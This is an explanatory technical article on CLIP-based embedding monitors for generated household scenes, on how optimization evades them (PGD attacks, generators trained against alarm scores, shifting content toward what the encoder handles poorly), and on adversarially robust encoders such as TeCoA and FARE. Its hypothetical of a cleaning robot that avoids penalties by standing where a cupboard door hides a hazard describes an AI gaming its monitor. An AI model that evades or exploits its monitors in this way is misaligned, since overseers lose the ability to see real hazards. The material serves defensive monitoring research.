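# Adversarially robust embedding models and held-out monitors as defenses against evasion

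## How embedding monitors work and why optimization defeats them

An embedding monitor is a program that evaluates images, text or simulated scenes using their embeddings. A neural network called an encoder, or embedding model, maps each item to a list of numbers (a vector, called its embedding) so that items with similar content get nearby vectors. The monitor then evaluates each item only by where its vector falls. Developers use such monitors to block unsafe images, clean training datasets and check a generative model's outputs.

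A well-documented weakness of embedding monitors is that a process searching for inputs with low alarm scores will tend to find inputs the monitor misjudges. The result is evasion, a change that lowers the alarm score without removing what the monitor is meant to catch. Defenses include encoders that resist small adversarial changes to the input, ensembles of independent encoders, and held-out monitors, whose output is never used for training or selection.

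### Embeddings and CLIP

Many embedding monitors are built on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs into the same vector space. The team trained it on 400 million captioned images collected from the internet. Each training step computes the similarity between every image and every caption in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the N matching pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The batch size was 32,768, so each step included more than a billion mismatched pairs.

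The result is a classifier that anyone can program in plain language. To sort photographs of cats and dogs, one embeds the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose embedding is closer to the image's. CLIP matched an older standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. But training preserves whatever helps to tell one caption from another, so if captions seldom mention how close a curtain hangs to a burner, training does little to make the encoder record it.

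"Closer" here means cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. If one first scales every vector to length 1, as CLIP does, the dot product alone gives the cosine (*Generative Models*, 2026). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a picture of a kitchen has the embedding (3, 4), the phrase "papers beside a lit stove" has (4, 3), and the phrase "an empty hallway" has (4, −3). All three have length 5. The picture's similarity to the first phrase is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and to the second (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

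### Monitors built on similarity

The simplest monitor stores a description and raises an alarm when an image's similarity to it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the kitchen above would trigger the alarm. The safety checker of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, works this way. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), the checker embeds each finished image with CLIP, compares it with 17 stored vectors representing unsafe concepts, and blacks out the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. Q16, an image-safety classifier, uses no thresholds. It finds the closest match to the image in a stored list of prompt embeddings, where one entry means "safe" and all the others mean "unsafe". *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still uses Q16 as one of its evaluators.

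A nearest-neighbour monitor compares an image with other images instead of with text. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,500 labelled reference images: 500 safe, 500 unsafe, and 500 in a buffer class for doubtful cases. The monitor gives each new image the label of the most similar reference image. It needs no further training, and an operator can extend it to a new kind of content by adding pictures of that content.

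Cluster maps let an operator evaluate a whole collection of outputs at once. The operator embeds thousands of a generator's outputs, groups nearby vectors, and inspects the groups. *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) applies this technique to generators of human faces, using embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder with no paired text encoder. The operator then tracks each cluster's share of the outputs. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) defines this share for text generators as the probability that a sample's embedding falls in a given cluster, and the same definition works for images. A cluster map can therefore reveal that a generator has begun to produce something nobody had written a description of.

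Embeddings hold a good deal of information of this kind. *Understanding Generative AI Content with Embedding Models* (2024) used them to separate real photographs from synthetic ones and to tell the outputs of different generators apart. But one set of synthetic responses blended in with the real data along the few directions of largest variation and stood out only when the analysis included more directions, so a map that kept too few of them would have missed it.

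### The household-scene example

Suppose a world generator, a model that produces environments for training other AI systems, makes household scenes for training robots and other agents. This is now ordinary practice. Real environments are expensive and slow to build and label, so the survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026) treats automatic scene generation as essential. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates whole houses from a written prompt, averaging 71 objects per room, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier methods. In late October 2026, Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, which generates interactive photorealistic worlds. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* quotes the company on its use for training robots and agents. At scale, such systems produce too much output for people to inspect by hand.

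Some of the scenes will contain a safety flaw. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sorts household hazards into five kinds: fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping, and danger to children. Its examples include curtains next to a lit stove, an appliance in a sink, and kitchen knives on a TV stand. The flaw is usually in how the objects are arranged, since curtains, stoves and knives are all normal in a home.

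An embedding monitor renders a few views of each scene, embeds them, and flags the scene if any view looks hazardous. The share of scenes it flags is its estimate of the share that have a flaw. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes have a flaw, and the monitor catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 18 of the 900 sound scenes. Its estimate is then 108 in 1,000, or 10.8%, which is close enough to the true 10% to be usable.

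These invented figures probably overstate the monitor's performance. Yao and colleagues sent vision-language models (systems that take images and answer in words) through simulated homes to report hazards. The best model they tested scored 34.7% on F1, a measure that combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of hazards found. A human inspector scored 98.0% on a sample of the tasks. The models mostly failed by overlooking hazards. An embedding monitor works differently, so the percentages do not transfer, but the type of error is relevant because optimizing for a low alarm score favors hazards that the monitor overlooks. Viewpoint also matters. When the team placed 3,042 candidate hazards by rule and had a model check ten rendered views of each, the model judged only 580 to be both clearly visible and convincing.

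### Where evasion comes from

The familiar case is a deliberate attacker. Croce and colleagues point out that someone who wants unsafe pictures in a public dataset has a reason to alter them until they pass the dataset's filter. In the household example, the attacker could be a supplier who gets paid for each scene that passes the check.

Training the generator can also create this pressure, if its developer rewards it for a low alarm. Reinforcement learning has a model try many outputs, gives each a numerical reward, and shifts the model towards outputs with higher rewards. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (2025) applies this to a scene generator, with the number of objects in the scene as the reward. Rewarding few alarms instead would take a small code change. Even selection alone exerts some pressure. In Pfaff and colleagues' system, for example,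 one AI model scores each draft of a scene, and another can undo changes when the score drops.

An agent acting in the scene can also put optimization pressure on the monitor. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever the monitor flags its camera view can avoid the penalty by taking papers off the stove. It can earn the same reward by learning to stand where an open cupboard door hides them.

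Evasion doesn't require the generator or the agent to intend to deceive. Suppose the developer simply discards the 108 scenes that the monitor flagged out of the earlier 1,000. Of the 892 left, 10 have a flaw. The true share of flawed scenes has fallen from 10% to 1.1%, but the monitor now flags none because it missed all 10. If the developer then trains the generator on the remaining scenes, the only flaws it learns from are those the monitor misses.

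In symbols, the alarm for a scene x is a(x) = h(x) + e(x), where h is the real hazard and e is the monitor's error. Optimization can lower a by lowering h or by finding scenes where e is strongly negative, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Other rewards can favor the second route. For example, a generator that is also rewarded for clutter gets more reward if it keeps its shelves overloaded, so exploiting an error in the monitor may be the easiest way to lower the alarm.

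Croce and colleagues showed, in an experiment with no attacker, that the encoder determined whether maximizing embedding similarity produced a meaningful image. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to maximize the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and that of a real photograph. The similarity rose, but the image became meaningless noise. With an encoder that they had trained to resist small perturbations, the same procedure produced recognizable versions of the photograph.

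How far this goes in practice depends on whether a sound scene or an error in the score is easier to reach. Mild selection on an imperfect score can help. In a study with 205 participants, the scenes of Pfaff and colleagues won 92% of comparisons for realism against other methods. But their system revises one scene at a time and does not retrain a generator on the score. Training over many thousands of scenes can exploit the same errors much more heavily.

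### Threat models and robust accuracy

To compare defenses, researchers first define a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) divides a threat model into the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and the attacker's knowledge.

Attackers who alter images are usually limited to norm-bounded perturbations. The attacker adds a pattern δ to an image x, and the size of δ must stay within a radius ε. Under the most common measure, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 4/255 allows a shift of four brightness levels, which people rarely notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose this limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and called for broader notions of similarity.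 The limit suits an attacker who wants to pass off a particular picture, but it suits a world generator poorly, because a generator has no original picture to stay close to and can rearrange the scene, for example by moving furniture. Evasion without such a limit is called unrestricted.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the monitor. For example, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) gives the attacker access to all of CLIP's weights and gradients. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the monitor, typically the encoder, which is often public. A generator that learns only from alarm scores has less information than either attacker, but it gets a great many tries.

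Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs perturbed by a specified attack. The two can differ widely. Croce and colleagues tested LAION's detector for unsafe images, a small classifier on top of CLIP embeddings. It recognized 99.6% of unmodified unsafe images, but only 28.2% under a grey-box attack with radius 8/255, in which the attacker knew the encoder but not the classifier. Under a white-box attack it recognized none. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and radius used to measure it, and a stronger attack can always lower it.

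### Projected gradient descent

The attack behind most of these figures is projected gradient descent (PGD), or a refinement of it. It is a search for the most damaging perturbation within the radius, and it runs as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a small random perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the monitor's loss (a number that grows as the monitor gets the image more wrong). For each pixel value, the gradient tells whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
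3. Move every pixel value a small step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, for anything from a handful of rounds to several hundred.

With a radius of four levels and steps of one, a pixel value that starts at 120 can rise to 124. If another step takes it to 125, the search resets it to 124. Changing one pixel has little effect, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the search adjusts them all together. Against a monitor with a stored description of a fire hazard, it would lower the image's similarity to that description even though the image still showed the papers on the stove.

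PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points that do more damage. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

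The same search serves to train robust networks. Mądry and colleagues set up a contest on two levels:

minimize over the weights θ: the average over the data of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss and y the correct label. The inner maximization is the attack, which PGD carries out. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images that PGD has just found. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tested, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the original CLIP as completely non-robust. The methods for repairing it, TeCoA and FARE, train CLIP's image encoder with the same inner maximization and outer minimization, but with different losses.

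## Training an encoder to resist small perturbations: TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA and FARE are both forms of adversarial fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained encoder on perturbed images. TeCoA pulls each perturbed image's embedding towards the text embedding of the correct label, while FARE pulls it towards the original CLIP's embedding of the unperturbed image.

### The TeCoA loss

Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (December 2022). They wanted a CLIP model that would resist attacks even on datasets and classes not used in fine-tuning. An embedding monitor needs the same property, because its operator may write a description such as "papers beside a lit stove" long after training.

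According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training breaks the alignment between images and text that lets people program CLIP in plain language. TeCoA is meant to preserve that alignment by including the text in the training loss.

Call the image encoder φ and the text encoder ψ. Each class k has a prompt t_k, such as "a photo of a stove", and f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)) is the similarity between image x and that prompt. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is

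L_TeCoA(x, y) = −log [ exp(f_y(x) / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / τ) ]

The fraction turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, so the loss is close to zero when the correct class gets nearly all of the probability. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues omit it from their formula for the loss. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) includes it and uses the value from CLIP's original training. The temperature makes a large difference because a cosine never exceeds 1. With 1,000 classes and no temperature, even an image with similarity 1 to the correct prompt and −1 to all the others would give the correct class a probability of only 0.7%. With τ = 0.01, a lead of just 0.05 in similarity makes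 one class about 148 times as probable as another.

Training then follows the two-level contest of Mądry and colleagues, with z as the perturbed image:

minimize over the weights of φ: the average over the data of [ max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L_TeCoA(z, y) ]

One training step runs as follows. The similarities are invented, and the example ignores all but two of the classes.

1. The training program draws a batch of labelled photographs from ImageNet, including one of a stove. It already has the embeddings of the 1,000 class prompts, which stay the same throughout because the text encoder does not change.
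2. The encoder embeds the stove photograph. Its similarity is 0.30 to "stove" and 0.25 to "dishwasher". At τ = 0.01, "stove" gets a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is 0.007.
3. PGD searches within the radius for a perturbation that raises the loss. It ends with a similarity of 0.26 to "stove" and 0.28 to "dishwasher". The probability of "stove" is now 12%, and the loss is 2.13.
4. The program computes the gradient of this higher loss with respect to the encoder's weights and adjusts them slightly, so that the perturbed photograph moves back towards "stove" and away from "dishwasher".
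5. The program discards the perturbed photograph and starts on the next batch, with a new search against the updated weights.

*TIMA* (2024), a later method in the same line, tracks the "logit margin", which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. In the example, the attack reduced this margin from 0.05 to -0.02.

Mao and colleagues also tried a lighter method, visual prompt tuning, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and learns extra values to add to its input. This method did better than fine-tuning when the loss contained no text, but worse when the loss included text. Most later work fine-tunes the weights.

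### What the TeCoA loss leaves open

Schlarmann and colleagues found two defects in TeCoA. One is that its loss uses only the text embeddings of the ImageNet classes, so it doesn't measure how an image's similarity to any other text changes.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three entries, with "stove" at (1, 0, 0), "dishwasher" at (0, 1, 0), and "papers beside a lit stove" at (0, 0, 1). Before fine-tuning, a picture of this hazard has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), so its similarity to the hazard phrase is 0.8. If fine-tuning moves the picture to (1, 0, 0), the gap between its similarity to "stove" and its similarity to "dishwasher" grows, and the TeCoA loss falls. But its similarity to the hazard phrase drops to zero, so a monitor that uses this phrase will not flag the picture. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries and ImageNet has 1,000 class names, so the loss constrains real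 embeddings far more than in this example, but none of those names describes papers next to a flame.

The other defect is that fine-tuning can stretch or shrink each image's embedding by a different factor without raising the loss, because cosine similarity ignores length. This is harmless to a monitor that uses only cosines, but it can badly hurt a system that uses the raw vector, such as a small classifier trained on embeddings or LLaVA, which feeds CLIP's output into a language model to answer questions about images.

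A developer could repair the second defect by retraining whatever reads the embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy solution to the first.

### The FARE loss

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), drops the text altogether. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and uses this loss:

L_FARE(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

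The FARE loss is the largest squared distance between the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of a perturbed image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. PGD searches for the perturbation as before, but now to maximize this distance. The weight update then reduces it.

FARE requires no labels because the original embedding serves as the target. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet only to make the comparison with TeCoA fair, and any collection of images would work. A developer who monitors household scenes could fine-tune on thousands of rendered rooms without labeling which ones contain a hazard.

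The frozen copy also prevents a degenerate solution. If the new encoder computed both φ(z) and φ(x), and training only pulled φ(z) towards φ(x), the encoder could reach a loss of zero by mapping every image to the same vector. Perturbations would then have no effect on the embedding, but the embedding would carry no information about the image.

The unperturbed image is itself one of the candidates for z, so the loss is at least ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖². If the largest distance is 1, the new embeddings of the clean image and of every perturbed version lie within 1 of the clean image's original embedding. The new embeddings of the clean and perturbed versions are therefore at most 2 apart. A small loss thus implies both robustness and fidelity to the original encoder.

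The new encoder can replace the old one without other changes if it produces nearly the same vectors. Developers have tuned everything built on CLIP to its original vectors, including the thresholds of safety checkers and the language models in systems like LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA and a similar system, OpenFlamingo, without retraining any other part.

Replacing the squared distance in the loss with the sum of absolute differences worked about equally well in tests. The loss covers only the encoder's summary vector for the whole image, but the encoder also outputs a vector for each small patch, and LLaVA reads those. Including the patch vectors in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement. However, a monitor that reads them relies on robustness that the encoder was not directly trained for.

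### How far a similarity score can move

Most embedding monitors use cosines, whereas FARE limits distances. Theorem 3.1 of Schlarmann and colleagues connects the two. For any image x and text t,

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_org(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ min( 2 / ‖φ_org(x)‖ , 2 / ‖φ(x)‖ ) · ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖

The proof is short. Write u for the original embedding, v for the new one, and d for the distance between them. The difference between the two cosines is the dot product of the unit text vector with u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖, and it can be no larger than the length of that second vector. Now add and subtract u/‖v‖:

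u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ = (u/‖u‖ − u/‖v‖) + (u − v)/‖v‖

The first part comes from the difference in length between u and v. Its size is | ‖v‖ − ‖u‖ | / ‖v‖, which is at most d/‖v‖, since two vectors cannot differ in length by more than the distance between them. The second part has size exactly d/‖v‖. Together they give a bound of 2d/‖v‖. Swapping u and v gives 2d/‖u‖, and the bound in the theorem is the smaller of the two.

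Suppose both vectors have length 10 and are a distance of 1 apart. The theorem then limits the change in similarity to 2/10 · 1 = 0.2. The kitchen scene has a similarity of 0.96, so its score could fall to 0.76, below the alarm threshold of 0.8. But because the two lengths are equal, the first part of the sum is zero and the actual limit is 0.1. The score therefore stays at 0.86 or above, and the alarm still goes off.

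The theorem holds for every text, so in principle it fixes TeCoA's first defect. In practice, the guarantee is stronger when the distance is smaller. Cui and colleagues measured this distance on images from 15 datasets, after scaling all embeddings to length 1. The average squared distance between FARE's embeddings of clean images and the original embeddings was 0.161, compared with 0.444 for TeCoA. For unit vectors the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos, so these figures correspond to average cosines of 0.92 and 0.78.

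FARE is clearly closer to the original, but not identical to it. A squared distance of 0.161 is a distance of about 0.4, so a shift of that size could change a similarity by up to 0.4 if it pointed straight along the text's vector. Most shifts will not point that way, but an operator who swaps in a FARE encoder should retest the old thresholds before relying on them.

### Why a low training loss is no certificate

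The proof of Theorem 3.1 works for any two image vectors, so the new embedding of a perturbed image can replace φ(x). If the developer knew the true maximum in the FARE loss for a given image, the theorem would bound how much any attack within the radius could change the monitor's score for that image.

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the distance it finds is only a lower limit on that maximum. Suppose the embedding vectors have length 10 and PGD reaches a distance of 1. The monitor's scores then seem able to change by at most 0.2. If PGD missed a perturbation that moves the embedding by 4, the correct bound on the change in scores is 0.8.

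Experiments confirm that weak searches miss many successful attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tested one of their fine-tuned encoders with ten-step PGD at a radius of 1/255 and measured an average accuracy of 31.95%. With AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, the same encoder scored 17.91% at the same radius. Schlarmann and colleagues, whose FARE training uses ten search steps, used 10,000 when they tried to make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, because the attack succeeded much less often with 500.

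The training loss is also an average over training images, and it doesn't cover perturbations larger than ε. A certificate requires a method that computes an upper limit on the change for the specific image, as certified similarity metrics do.

### The training recipe

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned both TeCoA and FARE for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. Each step changed a pixel value by 1/255, and each batch held 128 images. They trained one version of each encoder at a radius of 2/255 and another at 4/255, and marked the radius with a superscript, as in FARE² and FARE⁴.

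They estimate that this training takes about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. The original training took 32 epochs over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion image passes. Two epochs over 1.28 million images, with ten search steps and one weight update for each image, come to about 28 million passes. For a smaller CLIP encoder, Cui and colleagues report that training took about three hours for FARE and four for TeCoA. Most developers who can run an embedding monitor therefore have enough compute for this training.

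Schlarmann and colleagues' recipe differs a good deal from the one Mao and colleagues used. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the original TeCoA used two search steps per image over ten epochs, at a radius of 1/255. Two or three steps are enough in long training runs, but Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that a short run might need a more thorough search to compensate. TeCoA also performs better with the new settings, so comparing another method with the original TeCoA encoder overstates that method's advantage.

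They also compared two learning rates (the size of each weight update). The higher rate gave more robustness on ImageNet, and the lower rate gave better accuracy on clean images from other datasets. They chose the lower rate. A monitor that has to recognize things outside ImageNet benefits from the same choice.

### Successors that match predictions

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds two terms to TeCoA to keep the encoder from drifting. They had measured how far the weights moved from the original CLIP during fine-tuning and found that adversarial fine-tuning moved them further than ordinary fine-tuning did. They took this as a sign of overfitting to the training classes. Their loss is

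L = L_TeCoA + α · KL(P_adv ‖ P_org) + β · KL(P_adv ‖ P_clean)

P_adv is the set of class probabilities that the new encoder gives the perturbed image. P_org is the set that the original encoder gives the same perturbed image, and P_clean is the set that the new encoder gives the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. If the new encoder splits its probability evenly between "stove" and "dishwasher" where the original gave 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. Wang and colleagues set α and β to 1.

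Adding the P_org term mainly restored accuracy on clean images. Adding the P_clean term then provided most of the robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. The P_org term trains the new encoder to match the original CLIP's predictions on perturbed images, even though those predictions may be wrong because the original CLIP is not robust. The search tunes each perturbation to the new encoder, not the original, which probably limits the harm.

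Wang and colleagues got worse results when they matched embeddings instead of probabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict FARE, because they matched the original model's embedding of the perturbed image, while FARE matches its embedding of the clean image. They also trained on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. *AGFT* (2026) cautions that settings chosen for such a small dataset may not suit ImageNet, and retunes PMG-AFT's learning rate before comparing it with other methods.

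*AGFT* changes the target of the TeCoA loss. For an image of a stove, TeCoA's target is 100% for "stove" and 0% for each of the other 999 classes. *AGFT* instead uses the original CLIP's probabilities, adjusted by a temperature, so an image that the original model scored as 80% stove and 15% dishwasher should keep those scores under attack. These targets retain some of the original model's uncertainty, which matters for a monitor that raises an alarm at a threshold instead of just picking the most likely class.

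All of these methods still depend on a fixed list of texts, and Cui and colleagues worked out how this limits the protection. When a perturbation moves an image's embedding slightly away from the clean original, matching probabilities penalizes movement along the difference between the embeddings of each pair of class texts, weighted by the product of the two classes' probabilities. If the clean image gets 98% for "stove" and 1% each for "dishwasher" and "refrigerator", the weight is 0.0098 for stove against dishwasher and 0.0001 for dishwasher against refrigerator. The more confident the original classification, the more freely the embedding can drift in respects that the classification did not depend on, such as whether there is a hazard in the corner of an obvious kitchen.

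### Successors that change the text, the attention or the geometry

One remedy is to train with richer text. QT-AFT, the method from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, combines FARE-style matching of embeddings with detailed image captions instead of bare class names. A caption can mention that a curtain hangs over a burner, which no single class name does. AdvFLYP fine-tunes on image–caption pairs from the web and matches both embeddings and probabilities to those of the original model.

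Developers can also use more detailed text in the inner search. TeCoA's attack works against short template sentences, so it may only have to confuse "stove" with "dishwasher" and may leave the rest of the embedding unchanged. A semantic-aware attack instead lowers the image's average similarity to several full descriptions, which another model writes and checks for invented details. This attack disrupts more of the embedding, so an encoder trained against it has to preserve more of the image's content.

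TGA-ZSR adds loss terms for attention, here meaning a map of how strongly each part of the image relates to the text. These terms penalize the new encoder when its map departs from the original CLIP's. In the stove example, a perturbation might shift the match for "fire" from the burner to a blank wall while leaving the overall embedding roughly in place, so a loss on that embedding alone would barely change. The extra terms make training slower. Cui and colleagues measured 7.4 hours for TGA-ZSR, more than twice as long as for FARE.

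*Sim-CLIP* (2024) stays closer to FARE and also needs no labels. It uses a Siamese design, which passes two versions of an image through the same encoder and trains it to bring their embeddings together. Many methods that learn by comparing images need large batches to supply enough mismatched examples, but *Sim-CLIP* doesn't need large batches, so it is practical on modest hardware. GLADIATOR, another successor, spreads the set of embeddings over as many independent directions as possible and adds noise to them during training. Spreading them out is a useful aim for a monitor, because an encoder whose outputs lie along only a few directions has fewer ways to distinguish scenes.

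Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG, tries to penalize drift in the directions that carry meaning. FARE penalizes all directions equally, even though drift at right angles to every text embedding a monitor uses would do no harm. To find the meaningful directions, TRAG slightly changes the word embeddings that the text encoder receives for each class name and calculates how the encoder's output changes. Directions in which the output moves a lot get a heavier penalty. For each image, TRAG combines the penalties of the 1,000 class names, weighted by each name's similarity to the image under the original CLIP, and adds the result to the TeCoA loss. The penalties for all the class names only need to be computed once, which takes about six minutes.

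The results partly support the idea. TRAG's embeddings of clean images were further from the originals than FARE's, with an average squared distance of 0.242 compared with 0.161. Yet under attack TRAG kept 46.3% of the original model's correct predictions, and FARE kept 39.7%. Distance from the original is therefore an imperfect guide to what an encoder preserves. But when Cui and colleagues replaced TRAG's penalty with an equal penalty in all directions and left the rest of the training unchanged, the encoder still kept 44.6%. Weighting the directions therefore added less than two points, and most of the gain over FARE comes from elsewhere in the training, probably from the labels that the TeCoA loss brings back in.

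### The text encoder

All these methods leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged. That is reasonable for a monitor that compares scenes with descriptions its operator wrote, because an attacker cannot alter those descriptions. But if a monitor screens prompts or captions, a supplier could reword a caption until it no longer resembles the stored description of a hazard.

The FARE loss needs only one substantial change to train a text encoder. The frozen original encoder embeds the unaltered sentence, and the inner search looks for the small edit that moves the trained encoder's embedding furthest from that original embedding. Because text has no pixel values to shift gradually, the search has to try changes to letters or words instead of following a gradient directly. If the trained text encoder stays close to the original, it can work alongside a FARE image encoder, because both still produce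 vectors in nearly the same space as the original CLIP model.

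## What robust encoders gain and lose in accuracy and coverage

Robust encoders withstand many attacks that defeat the original CLIP, but they recognize fewer unmodified images. The loss is small for everyday objects and severe for some less familiar content, so an operator who checks only average accuracy can easily miss the severe losses.

### The 2024 evaluation

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the comparison that later work uses as its baseline. They tested the original, FARE and TeCoA versions of ViT-L/14, the large CLIP image encoder that LLaVA uses, on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the encoder had to pick the right class name for each image without training on that dataset.

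They measured clean accuracy on all the test images and robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset. For robust accuracy, they ran two attacks from AutoAttack for 100 steps each. Both are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the classification loss, and the other narrows the gap between the correct class and a chosen wrong class. The full AutoAttack adds two more attacks, which could lower the robust accuracies further but not raise them.

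The table gives the average accuracy over the 13 datasets, in percent. The superscripts give the training radius in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack radius 2/255 | Attack radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE² | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |

FARE⁴ loses 12 points of clean accuracy but classifies about a third of the images correctly under the stronger attack, where CLIP gets none right. TeCoA⁴ is about as robust but loses 19 points, so FARE's main advantage is its smaller loss of clean accuracy. Its half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 is too small to be meaningful, because sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each average with 1,000 images per dataset.

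One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, also distorts the averages. The task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumor, so guessing gets 50% right. CLIP scores 52.0% on it and FARE⁴ scores 50.0%. Under attack at 4/255, FARE⁴ scores 50.2%, probably because it gives nearly every sample the same answer, not because it is robust. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE⁴ and 30.9% for TeCoA⁴.

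### Where the coverage goes

The losses differ enormously between kinds of content. This table shows nine of the datasets, again in percent.

| Content | CLIP, clean | FARE², clean | FARE⁴, clean | FARE⁴, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (STL-10) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 74.4 |
| Assorted objects (CalTech101) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 64.1 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 50.7 |
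| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 30.9 |
| Textures | 55.2 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 17.3 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 12.5 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 11.1 |

FARE⁴ loses 3.3 points of accuracy on common objects but 44.3 on EuroSAT's satellite images. Guessing among EuroSAT's ten classes would score 10%, and FARE⁴ keeps only about a sixth of CLIP's advantage over guessing. Training with a smaller radius helps little, since FARE² scores 25.4%. TeCoA scores only slightly higher, with 26.1% at the smaller radius and 22.5% at the larger, so the problem is not specific to FARE's training loss.

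Robustness also varies between datasets. Under attack, FARE⁴ keeps more than three quarters of its correct answers on common objects but only about a fifth on car models and flowers. When classes look alike, as flower species do, a small shift in the embedding is enough to change the answer. The common objects may also have been easier to defend because their images were smaller. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked that dataset, STL-10, at its original 96 by 96 pixels, which gives the attacker 27,648 values to change instead of the 150,528 in a full-size image.

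A generator of worlds can make its monitor's encoder less accurate on average by changing the mix of content, without any adversarial perturbation. Suppose 95% of the generator's scenes are everyday rooms and 5% are as unfamiliar to the encoder as satellite images. If FARE⁴'s accuracies on common objects (96.0%) and satellite images (18.3%) applied to the two groups, its average would be about 92%. If training the generator to trigger few alarms raised the unfamiliar share to half, the average would fall to 57%.

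An operator should therefore measure clean accuracy separately for each kind of scene the generator can produce, including rare ones. Testing a house with a rooftop greenhouse or a kitchen seen from directly above may matter more than testing another thousand ordinary kitchens.

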